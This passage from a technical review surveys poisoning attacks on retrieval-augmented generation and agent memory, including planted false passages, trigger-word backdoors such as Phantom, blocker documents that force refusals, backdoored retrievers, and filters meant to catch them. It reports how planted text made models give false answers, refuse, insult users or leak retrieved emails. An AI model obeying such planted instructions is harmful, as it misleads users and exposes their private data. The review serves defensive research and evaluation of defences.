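The attack worked well on Contriever, a retriever trained on text without labelled pairs of questions and passages. The researchers added ten passages to a corpus of 2.6 million and tested the attack on new questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google searches. At least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for 98.1% of these questions. When they planted 50 passages optimised on NQ, at least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. Three retrievers trained on labelled pairs were more resistant, with rates of 19% to 34% on NQ even with 50 planted passages.

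The attacker needed the retriever's weights, and passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another. None of them worked on BM25, an older search method that matches words instead of embeddings. Replacing tokens also left the text so unnatural that a simple filter could catch it.

Such passages also do little to change answers. When *PoisonedRAG* tested them in a complete system, the retriever returned them almost every time, but the generator gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1% of NQ questions.

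### Two conditions and a passage in two parts

Wei Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG to control the answer as well. Their attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few passages to the corpus. The attacker can't read the rest of the corpus or send queries to the generator. Each passage has to reach the top $k$ results for the chosen question (the retrieval condition) and lead the generator to the chosen answer (the generation condition).

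These conditions can conflict. The closest possible match for a question is the question itself, which contains no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may be worded too differently from the question to rank highly. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, $P = S \oplus I$, where $S$ helps the passage get retrieved and $I$ leads the model to the wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote each $I$, a false text of about 30 words, and the researchers tested whether a model that read it would give the wrong answer. Producing a text that worked took fewer than three attempts on average.

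A black-box attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the question itself as $S$. A white-box attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a system uses a public retriever, and can use gradients to adjust $S$ and bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's.

The researchers tested each part separately on NQ and two other sets of questions. HotpotQA requires facts from more than one article, and MS-MARCO comes from Bing searches. These are the black-box success rates with PaLM 2, a Google model:

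| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| $I$ only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, adding the question to the false texts did not help, because the retriever already returned nearly all of them without it. On the other two datasets, the attack often failed without the question but rarely failed with it.

The three corpora held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the system retrieved five passages per question. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, black-box success ranged from 88% to 99%. White-box success ranged from 74% to 99%, so knowing the retriever did not reliably help. The researchers suspect that adjusting $S$ sometimes damaged the meaning of the text, and that repeating the question may also make the generator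 more likely to give the attacker's answer.

A larger corpus made little difference. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the black-box attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The planted passages only have to outrank the few passages closest to the question, however many others the corpus contains.

Two details of the test make these rates look somewhat too high. The software counted any answer containing the attacker's text as a success, including one that credited the wrong composer "in an alternate universe" and then named the real one. When people read GPT-4's answers on NQ, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. PaLM 2 had answered only 70% of the NQ questions correctly before the attack, so at least 27 of its 97 wrong answers were to questions it had already failed.

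The attacker has to know the question in advance, but not its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the NQ questions, black-box success fell only from 97% to 87%. The system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of the answers changed as a result, so an operator who tried random questions would probably notice nothing.

### Counting the false passages

In the main NQ test, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were false, so the generator received almost no other text. The researchers then set the number of false passages directly. For comparison, the last column shows how often a generator would give the false answer if it copied its answer from one of the five passages at random.

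| False passages among five | Attack success rate on NQ | Copying at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 20% |
| 2 | 76% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

In the experiment, one false passage was enough to produce the false answer almost half the time. Suppose one of five passages retrieved for the OpenAI question names Tim Cook. A generator that followed the majority of passages would ignore that one if the other four named the real chief executive. But the other four may only share the question's subject, and then the false passage may be the only one that answers the question directly.

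Retrieving more passages dilutes the false ones, but not enough to stop the attack. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about five of them false, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 retrieved passages and GPT-3.5-turbo. It succeeded on 67% of questions from NQ, 87% from HotpotQA and 64% from MS-MARCO. The HotpotQA results may differ so much because the second study used a different generator and newly written false passages.

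### One passage instead of five

To plant five passages per question, an attacker must make five edits or posts, and some attackers may have only one opportunity. Later attacks are therefore designed to work with a single false passage, even when the model also retrieves correct ones.

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses poisoned text that mentions the correct answer but presents it as outdated. One version uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the template into more natural prose. Rejecting claims that contradict older ones is not an adequate defense, because the generator would also reject true updates, such as news that a company has changed its chief executive.

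*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, which supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines similar ideas in a passage telling how invented events overturned the accepted answer and several institutions endorsed the new one.

Lu and colleagues compared the attacks with one planted passage per question. The ranges cover four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

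| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The NQ test was unusually easy for the attacker. The index held only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. On average, more than two of the five passages retrieved for a question were planted, although only one had been written for that question.

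The MS-MARCO index, with 9,139 clean passages, was more realistic. On this index, ToxicRAG was at most four percentage points ahead of the best earlier attack. Its planted passages reached the top five for 66% of questions, compared with 88% for PoisonedRAG, but its success rate with Llama 3 8B was 62%, compared with PoisonedRAG's 37%. So once retrieved, ToxicRAG's passages nearly always succeeded, while PoisonedRAG's failed more often than they worked. The newer attack is retrieved less often in exchange for more influence over the generator.

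The ranking at the top of the table is uncertain because each figure comes from one run. With Llama 3 8B on NQ, ToxicRAG scored 88% in the main test and 71% in another experiment that reported the same settings. That 17-point gap is much larger than its five-point lead over AuthChain with that model. The large lead both methods have over a single PoisonedRAG passage is more certain.

### A reranker trained only on clean data

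In most of these tests, the retriever passed its results straight to the generator. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a reranker, as many working systems do. The retriever found 100 candidates, and the reranker chose five of them for the generator. The researchers fine-tuned the reranker on ordinary questions and passages, without any examples of attacks.

The table gives attack success rates on NQ with Llama3-8B as the generator and five planted passages per question.

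| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| False text without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The reranker also raised accuracy without an attack, from 33.4% to 37.4%, so in this test the protection cost nothing in accuracy.

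The retriever compares only embeddings, and copying the question into a passage moves the passage's embedding closer to the question's. A reranker processes the question and the passage together as one text, so it can relate each word of one to every word of the other. Yang and colleagues argue that this lets it detect when an inserted question doesn't fit the surrounding passage. Running a reranker on millions of passages would take too long, but running it on 100 is practical.

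The results support this explanation. False text without the question lost the least effectiveness. With a reranker, PoisonedRAG did only about seven points better than such text, so copying the question had lost most of its benefit.

However, the researchers also appended the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which removes much of the advantage of a passage that already contains it. The reported rates reflect both the reranking and this added step, so reranking alone may give less protection.

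An attacker who expects a reranker can recover most of the loss. The researchers' adapted attack succeeded 72.2% of the time on the same test with access to the reranker's weights and 63.0% without access. With the weights and only one planted passage per question, it reached 58.6%. Passages made for one reranker also worked on another. On HotpotQA, success fell only from 72.8% to 65.8% when the researchers changed the reranker.

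### More correct passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on five question datasets and two expanded versions of each. Several of them had also worked on CorruptRAG. The expansions added passages with the correct answers to the target questions, so they changed what the corpus contained as well as its size. These are the success rates on the original datasets and their medium expansions:

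| Attack | NQ | NQ expanded | HotpotQA | HotpotQA expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

The paper's summary names the template version of CorruptRAG as the one that remained effective in the harder tests, but in these results only the rewritten version did.

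The original NQ corpus has few correct passages that could be retrieved alongside false ones. Lu and colleagues' sample of 100 questions had only 115 to 127 relevant passages in total. The expansion reduced the planted share of retrieved passages from 96% to 48% for PoisonedRAG, but the attack's success rate fell much further. In the earlier counting test, two false passages out of five were enough for 76% success. The two studies' setups differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that the clean passages in the expanded corpus gave the right answer instead of merely covering the same subject.

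Corpus size is therefore a poor guide to safety. A company folder with only one page on warranties is an easy target. Adding a million pages on other subjects would not protect it, but adding several independent pages with the correct warranty period would help.

Researchers have studied attacks on the corpus more than ways to protect it. Xu and colleagues counted 42 studies whose main attack poisons a knowledge base, but only four whose main defence protects one before retrieval. Most of the defences they reviewed act later, for example by filtering the retrieved passages.

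### Other system designs and newer models

More elaborate systems gave some protection. Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to use retrieved text and reviews its own output, and on Corrective RAG, which first judges the quality of the passages. The attack still succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. A planted passage is relevant to the question, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject it. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps, at 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

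Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks succeeded far less often against systems that retrieve text only when a query appears to need it. A planted passage can't affect an answer if the system doesn't retrieve anything. The attacks were also weaker in conversations with several turns, but agents that relied on retrieval remained vulnerable.

They also found retrievers that compare embeddings by inner product more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. An inner product depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction, so an attacker has two ways to raise the score. PoisonedRAG reports the same pattern for white-box attackers on MS-MARCO, where attacks succeeded 90% of the time with the inner product and 83% with cosine similarity. But black-box attackers did slightly better with cosine similarity on all three datasets.

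Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the leading language models were still easily misled by poisoned passages. Larger models may be somewhat harder to mislead. The adapted attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded on 83.4% of NQ questions against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67.2% against a 14-billion-parameter one. In the Llama 3 family, the rate fell from 80.8% with 3 billion parameters to 72.2% with 8 billion. The rate also fell with size in both families on the other two datasets.

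Two sizes per family are too few to predict the behavior of much larger models. Even the 2026 experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo or open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which were far behind the best models of that year. Greater ability may also not be enough to resist the attack, because the prompt in the PoisonedRAG tests instructed the generator to answer from the supplied passages, and answering from memory instead would have violated that instruction.

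## Passages that act on a trigger, block answers or sit in an agent's memory

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a question in advance and wants one false answer to it. But an attacker who wants a chatbot to disparage a company can't list every question people will ask about the company. Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 attack studies and found that 31 targeted unknown future queries or records the attacker couldn't name beforehand. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies in their survey dealt with such attacks.

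### A trigger word that fetches the passage

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) builds a backdoor from a single document. The attacker chooses a word that people use naturally, such as a brand name. When a query contains the word, the retriever returns the planted passage, which holds a command for the generator. When the word is absent, the retriever should not return the passage, and the system should answer as usual.

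Unlike an ordinary backdoor, Phantom changes no weights, because the retriever already reacts to every word in a query. If adding "Netflix" shifts the embeddings of most queries in a similar direction, an attacker can write a passage whose embedding lies in that direction. The researchers do this by minimising

$$L_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{sim}(p,\, q_j) - \mathrm{sim}(p,\, q_j \oplus t)\big]$$

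where $p$ is the passage, $q_j$ is an ordinary query, $q_j \oplus t$ is the same query with the trigger added, and sim compares their embeddings. Suppose the passage scores 0.3 against a query and 0.8 once the query includes the trigger. If the fifth-best ordinary passage scores 0.6, the planted one reaches the top five only with the trigger.

Repeating the trigger word in the passage failed every time, probably because the retriever responds to the meaning of the whole text. The researchers therefore replaced tokens one by one to lower the loss. For the trigger "Xbox", a string of 32 optimised tokens missed the top five results for 82.3% of queries, while 128 tokens missed them for only 4%. Some words make poor triggers because they hardly change a query's embedding. Of the 198 words the researchers tried, about half worked by a fairly loose criterion.

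The passage also has to make the generator follow the planted command. Some models followed it as written, and for others the researchers added a second optimised string to make them do so. Phantom is therefore a form of indirect prompt injection as well as a backdoor.

They tested it on MS-MARCO, with 25 real queries for each trigger and three runs.

| Goal | Generator | Rate without the attack | Rate with the attack |
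|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Llama 3 8B | 7–19% | 75–93% |
| Refuse to answer | Gemma 7B | 49–57% | 67–85% |
| Express hatred of a brand or person | Four models | 0% | 80–96% |
| Insult the user | Vicuna 7B | – | 52% |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | – | 28% |
| Email the retrieved text to someone | Llama 3 8B | – | 64% |

The refusal rates overstate the attack's effect, because Gemma 7B already refused about half the queries without it. With "Spotify" as the trigger, its refusals rose only from 57.3% to 66.7%, so the attack affected at least 22% of the queries it would otherwise have answered. For Llama 3 with "iPhone", that figure is at least 73%. The expressions of hatred also vary in seriousness, since Llama 3 often opened with the hostile sentence and then answered the question properly.

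The refusal attack worked less often on larger models. Without access to the generator's weights, it succeeded on 51% to 68% of queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often these models refuse without the attack, so GPT-4 may have refused some of these queries anyway.

The attack depends heavily on the retriever, so the attacker needs to know more about it than about the other documents. In the main tests, Contriever failed to return the planted passage for at most 10.7% of triggered queries, but two other retrievers failed on 7% to 62%. A passage made for Contriever reached the top five results 16% of the time with a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and never with two unrelated retrievers. A passage optimised with MS-MARCO queries still reached the top five every time on a different corpus, Natural Questions.

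Even so, the attack worked on a real product whose retriever the researchers did not know. Chat with RTX, from the chip company NVIDIA, answers questions about files on the user's own computer. The researchers gave it about 50,000 emails and one planted file with the trigger word "credit". A query containing the word made the system print the emails it had retrieved, while a query about finance without the word did not retrieve the planted file. The researchers showed examples but did not report how often the attack worked. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

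### One document that stops an answer

A business owner might want a review site's assistant to give no answer about the business rather than summarise its bad reviews. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call blocking answers "jamming". A refusal arouses less suspicion than a false answer because retrieval systems often lack information and a refusal gives the user no claim to check.

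The attacker adds one "blocker" document. It starts with a copy of the target query, so that it gets retrieved, and continues with 50 tokens that make the generator decline to answer. These tokens have to work even though the other four retrieved passages may well contain the answer.

To find them, the attacker needs no access to any weights, only permission to query the system and edit the document. Starting from meaningless text, a program tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each, and keeps the candidate

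$$b^{*} = \arg\max_{b}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E(A_b),\, E(R)\big)$$

Here $A_b$ is the system's answer with candidate $b$ in the corpus, $R$ is a refusal the attacker wrote, and $E$ is any embedding model available to the attacker. The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,100 queries, to produce one blocker. Limiting how often one person can ask the same question would make this search much harder.

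Shafran and colleagues counted a query as jammed only if the system answered it before the attack, correctly or not, and didn't answer it afterwards. This avoids the problem with Phantom's refusal rates. They used GPT-4-Turbo to judge whether each response was an answer, because refusals varied too much for a simple comparison. One refusal to a question about the number of seasons of a television series had a similarity of 0.78 to the original answer and 0.34 to the refusal the attacker was aiming for.

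The retriever returned the blocker for over 97% of target queries and for none of the other queries tested. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the attack jammed between 28% and 73% of queries. Llama 2 7B was among the easiest to jam, at 58% to 72%, and Mistral 7B was among the hardest, at 28% to 45%.

Passages that explicitly told the model to ignore the other passages and decline to answer jammed up to 90% of queries, but this works only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text. The researchers also had GPT-4 write plausible blocking passages. One stated that details of where a film was shot were hard to find, and the system then gave no answer. These passages contain no instructions or gibberish, but they jammed at most 53% of queries and usually far fewer.

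Optimised blockers are much less effective on models they weren't optimised for. They jammed at most 19% of queries on another of the six models, and at most 13% on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers optimised blockers directly against larger models, they jammed one query out of ten with GPT-4o and three out of ten with GPT-4o mini and with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rephrasing the question also made the attack less effective. The retriever usually still returned the blocker, but the system failed to answer only 2% to 16% of the rephrased questions.

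Safety training may make jamming easier. Among three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 was the easiest to jam and had the best overall score on a trustworthiness benchmark. A model that readily refuses doubtful requests may also be easier to make refuse harmless ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a safety test that rewards refusals would not reveal this weakness.

Phantom can block every question that contains a chosen word, but the attacker needs the weights of the retriever or a similar one. Jamming requires only queries, but each blocker document covers a single question. With jamming, an attacker who wanted to hide a company's bad reviews would have to guess how customers phrase their questions or make many blocker documents.

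### Backdoors in the retriever

Phantom finds a word that an unmodified retriever already reacts to. An attacker who trains the retriever can choose any trigger. Most of these attacks use both model weights and retrieved text, with the altered retriever responding to the trigger and a planted passage supplying the content.

Developers usually train a retriever with a contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(q, p^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s(q, k)/\tau\big)}$$

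where $s$ is the similarity between a query $q$ and a passage, $p^{+}$ is the passage that answers the query, and $k$ runs over that passage and a set of wrong ones. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training pulls $q$ towards $p^{+}$ and away from the rest. If $q$ contains a trigger and $p^{+}$ is a passage the attacker wants users to see, the same calculation plants a backdoor.

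*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a retriever backdoor that requires no mislabeled training data. The researchers put grammatical errors into 20% of the training questions and into their correct passages, which trained the retriever to match text containing errors with other text containing errors. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the corpus (0.048%) to stand for the attacker's content. Users who make grammatical mistakes in their questions trigger the backdoor without knowing it.

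Developers often improve retrievers by training them with "hard negatives", wrong passages that closely resemble the right one, but this made the attack stronger. On one dataset, using only hard negatives raised the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 59.9%. The hard negatives contained no planted errors, so the errors reliably marked the right passage. However, planted passages then also appeared for 14.5% of correctly written questions, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

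In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to match triggers with planted passages that supported the attacker's chosen answer. A user would download the retriever and knowledge base together as an add-on for a language model, whose own weights stay unchanged. Some triggers were rare strings for the attacker to use, and others were ordinary polite phrases that a user might type. When questions contained the rare strings, four language models gave the attacker's exact answer 64% to 90% of the time across four datasets. With a clean retrieval system, the rate was 10% or less in all but one combination of model and dataset.

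In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the attacker supplies only the retriever and plants no text. The victim is a search agent, which reads the results of one search and then decides whether to search again. The researchers trained the retriever on 27,500 clean and 2,750 poisoned examples, so that the word "author" made it return an article on Pavia Cathedral that was already in the corpus. The article was irrelevant to most of the questions.

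| | Trigger | Planted text | Result with the trigger | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical errors | 10,000 passages | A planted passage in the top five for 9–52% of questions | 0.3–1.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Rare strings | Passages supporting false answers | The attacker's answer to 64–90% of questions | Correct answers changed by −4 to +2 percentage points |
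| Xu, Hua and Xiao | The word "author" | None | The chosen article in the top three of every search for 99.8–100% of questions | The article appeared at least once for 1.8–2.7% |

The results in the first row measure what was retrieved, not how the model answered. In their main comparison, Long and colleagues tested the clean retriever only on questions without errors, so ordinary sensitivity to errors may account for some of the 9% to 52%.

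In the third study, the backdoor kept working when the agent changed its searches, because the system sent the user's original question, which contained the trigger, to the retriever with each new query. A system that sent only the agent's own queries might lose the trigger after the first search, unless the agent repeated it.

The useless article made the agent search about once more per question, but the F1 score of its answers, which measures overlap with the correct answer, still fell by 22 to 30 points. In another version, Xu, Hua and Xiao trained the retriever to prolong the search. At the strongest setting, the agent made 78% to 88% more searches and took 80% to 126% longer. The operator would pay for the extra computation and get worse answers.

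Users could easily set off such a backdoor by accident. With a third version, which hid useful evidence, F1 on 90 unaltered questions that happened to contain "author" was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retriever. Fine-tuning for five more passes through the clean training set didn't remove the backdoor. The score on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5 afterwards, compared with 25.6 before and about 54 on clean questions.

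*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) argues that most retriever backdoors depend on poisoned training or fine-tuning data, which is often impractical for an attacker to arrange. An attacker can avoid this difficulty by publishing a trained retriever, since many developers download one to save the cost of training. In the third study, the attacker changed no documents in the corpus, so an operator who checked all of them would find nothing wrong.

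The backdoor can instead be in the generator. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024), the backdoor makes the generator copy out the retrieved documents. With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack extracted documents word for word from a small Gemma model 94.1% of the time, averaged over four datasets. The attack targets the private documents and doesn't need to alter them.

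### Records that outlast the session

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes about the user, past tasks and methods that worked. When a new task begins, software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, much as a RAG system does with passages. However, the agent writes these notes itself, and it may base them on something an outsider wrote.

Suppose an AI office assistant reads a supplier's web page that claims the office has already chosen this supplier for all its paper. If the assistant saves the claim as a note, it will retrieve the note when asked to order paper next month, with no further action by the attacker. The web page will no longer be in the prompt, and the note may look like a preference the user expressed.

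The number of affected tasks depends on how often the software retrieves the note and how often the note changes what the agent does. If the agent performs 200 later tasks, retrieves the note for 10% of them and follows it half the time, the note affects 10 tasks. If the software instead includes the note in every prompt, as it may do with general preferences, the note affects 100. If several users share a memory, one person's note can also reach the others.

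Deleting the original note may not undo the poisoning. An agent that ordered from the supplier might save a record of the successful order, then retrieve it in later tasks as a good example to follow. Because this record is true, it is harder to recognise as a result of poisoning.

AgentPoison plants a backdoor by poisoning an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025). A survey by Xu and colleagues groups it with two other attacks on memory, MINJA and MemoryGraft, in which planted records influence what an agent later retrieves, plans or does.

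A new agent's memory may hold only 50 notes, so a planted note about paper suppliers may be the only one on that subject. But a user can read through 50 notes if the software shows them.

The Chat with RTX experiment showed that a planted file could make a real product reveal emails, but the researchers planted the file themselves, so it isn't evidence that criminals have done the same. DuckDuckGo's false report of President Trump's death reached real users, but it is unclear from the incident how much the planted posts contributed. Counting planted posts or notes would measure only how often people try this. To measure the effect of planted text, a tester would have to ask the same questions with and without it, as Shafran and colleagues did with their blockers.

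## Filters that screen retrieved passages, and how they were tested

An operator can put a filter between the retriever and the generator to reject suspicious passages before they enter the prompt. The filter may miss a false passage or reject a legitimate one. Both errors matter, because a filter that rejected everything would stop every attack but leave the model to answer without any retrieved text.

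### Unnatural text

A perplexity filter runs each passage through a small language model, such as GPT-2, and rejects those with unusually high perplexity. This works well against passages full of optimised tokens, but PoisonedRAG's false texts came from GPT-4 and read normally. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of false and genuine passages overlapped considerably. A genuine parts list or a badly scanned letter can easily have higher perplexity than a fluent false passage. Xu and colleagues describe this as a general mismatch, since many filters look for anomalies while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus.

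*PoisonedRAG* reports that removing exact copies doesn't help either. The attack's success rates stay the same because the five false passages for each question are all worded differently.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, look for uneven text instead. Their filter, RAGuard, retrieves 15 passages rather than five and cuts each passage $R$ into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$. With $f$ for the logarithm of perplexity, it calculates

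$$\mathrm{PD} = f(R_1) - f(R_2), \qquad \mathrm{PM} = \max\big(f(R_1),\, f(R_2)\big)$$

RAGuard compares these values with those of 1,000 passages from the corpus. It rejects a passage if PD falls in the lowest or highest 2.5%, or if either PM or the passage's similarity to the question falls in the highest 2.5%. A PoisonedRAG passage is a copied question followed by an invented paragraph, so its two parts may differ sharply and the whole may match the question unusually closely. A legitimate FAQ entry has the same layout and could fail the same tests.

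Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG on three datasets and report that it missed 3.8% to 7.6% of the false passages and rejected 2.8% to 9.9% of the legitimate ones. But one step in the published method, setting the similarity threshold from random passages, can't work as described. The retriever selects passages for their similarity to the question, so nearly all of them would exceed that threshold. Cheng and colleagues presumably set it some other way in their experiments.

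### Passages that resemble one another

An attacker who plants five passages for a question makes the same claim five times. Zhou and colleagues' system, TrustRAG, therefore sorts the retrieved passages' embeddings into two clusters and discards a tight cluster if its members also share much of their wording. The wording check protects clean passages that share a cluster with a single false one, but it also lets the false one through. When one passage in five was false, this first stage cut the attack's success rate on NQ questions only from 73% to 50% with Llama 3.1 8B.

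A second stage reduced the attack's success rate to 9%. In this stage, the model writes what it can about the question without using the retrieved passages, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. This Llama model could answer 70% of the NQ questions without retrieval, but only 38% of those in HotpotQA, where the attack still succeeded 18% of the time after both stages. The second stage would probably help even less with questions about a company's warranty period or last week's news, which the model has never learned.

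In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) introduced RAGDefender, which uses clusters and shared distinctive words to estimate how many passages are false. It then removes that many passages, choosing those that lie closest together. Kim, Lee and Koo report that it cut attack success against Google's Gemini from 89% to as low as 2% when false passages outnumbered legitimate ones four to one.

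Both methods treat agreement between passages as a possible sign of poisoning, but legitimate passages often agree too. Ten newspapers may print the same news agency report, and five pages of a company's website may give the same warranty period. Adding correct pages to a corpus makes a false page less effective, but a clustering filter may then reject the correct pages.

### Attention and stacked checks

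Attention filters use the generator's attention to detect passages that control its answer, since such a passage should receive more attention than the others. A legitimate passage should too if it is the only one containing the answer, so a filter may flag it by mistake. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that the published false-positive rates of one such filter, AV-Filter, range from 5% to 45%.

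Bin Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, uses three checks. The first re-embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a second model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second rejects passages whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. When these two checks give different results for a passage, a language model answers the question from memory and rejects the passage if the two answers strongly conflict, unless the passage shows signs of a genuine update. TRIS keeps any passage the model can't judge.

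A legitimate passage could fail the first check by covering the subject in an unusual way, the second by repeating the question as its title, and the third by reporting a change that the model hasn't learned about.

TRIS cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Attackers who reworded the question copied into their passages got past the second check and succeeded on 32% of NQ questions. Running the third check every time reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed 16 points below that of a system not under attack. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this gap to the third check rejecting evidence that multi-step questions need.

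Stacking checks helps most when they fail on different passages. Three checks that each miss half of the false passages would together miss 12.5% if their errors were independent, but 50% if the same well-written passages got past all three. The theoretical analysis of RAGuard multiplies the miss rates of its tests, which underestimates the combined miss rate if the same passages tend to pass them all.

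### Test passages that contain the question

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every false passage. Kumar and Sahaym suspected that this explained some filters' good results. They built a detector that does little more than search each passage for the question. On NQ, it caught every false passage and rejected only 2.5% of the genuine ones. In a medical corpus, word count alone perfectly separated false passages from genuine ones, because the false passages were much shorter.

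They then surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight had used false passages that contained the question, and five others had used passages that stood out because of their length or repetition. In the test of D-SCAN, another attention filter, every honest passage had exactly 100 words and the false ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations had neither problem in this form, and six gave too little detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 did not report the false-positive rate at the threshold they used.

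For their main experiment, Kumar and Sahaym took the NQ passages released with PoisonedRAG, deleted the question from each and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions.

| Filter | False passages missed, with the question | Without it | Honest passages rejected, with the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
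| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Search for the question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages left out the question. The attack is less effective without the question, but it still succeeded 69% of the time on the full Natural Questions (NQ) corpus, and RAGuard would miss most of those passages.

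TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because the five false passages still resembled one another. Zhou and colleagues also found that TrustRAG worked about equally well with and without the question. Kumar and Sahaym regard the resemblance between passages as another artefact of how PoisonedRAG builds them, and an attacker who plants only one passage would avoid it.

They also ran the released code of both filters on the five passages that the retriever ranked highest. With the question included, an average of 4.79 of the five were false. TrustRAG left the generator with no passages for 84 of the 100 questions, so a high removal rate here is little evidence that the filter can distinguish false passages from genuine ones. Without the question, an average of 2.40 were false. TrustRAG removed 85% of these and RAGDefender 60%.

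### Good ranking and bad decisions

A filter can give false passages higher suspicion scores than honest ones and still let them through if those scores don't exceed its threshold. Suppose a filter rejects passages that score above 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Passages | Suspicion scores | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest passages | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0 |
| Four false passages | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 4 |
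| The same false passages after the attacker lengthens them | 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0 |

The lengthened passages score higher than the honest ones in 15 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but the filter now misses all four lengthened passages. A threshold of 0.25 would catch three of them without rejecting any honest passage.

Kumar and Sahaym saw this happen to a detector they had trained. It had learned to flag short passages, so when they padded the false medical passages to normal length with shuffled words, its miss rate rose from zero to 98.6%, though its AUROC was still 0.953. A threshold that rejected 5% of legitimate passages would have lowered the miss rate to 32.1%. A different type of model trained on the same features missed none of the padded passages.

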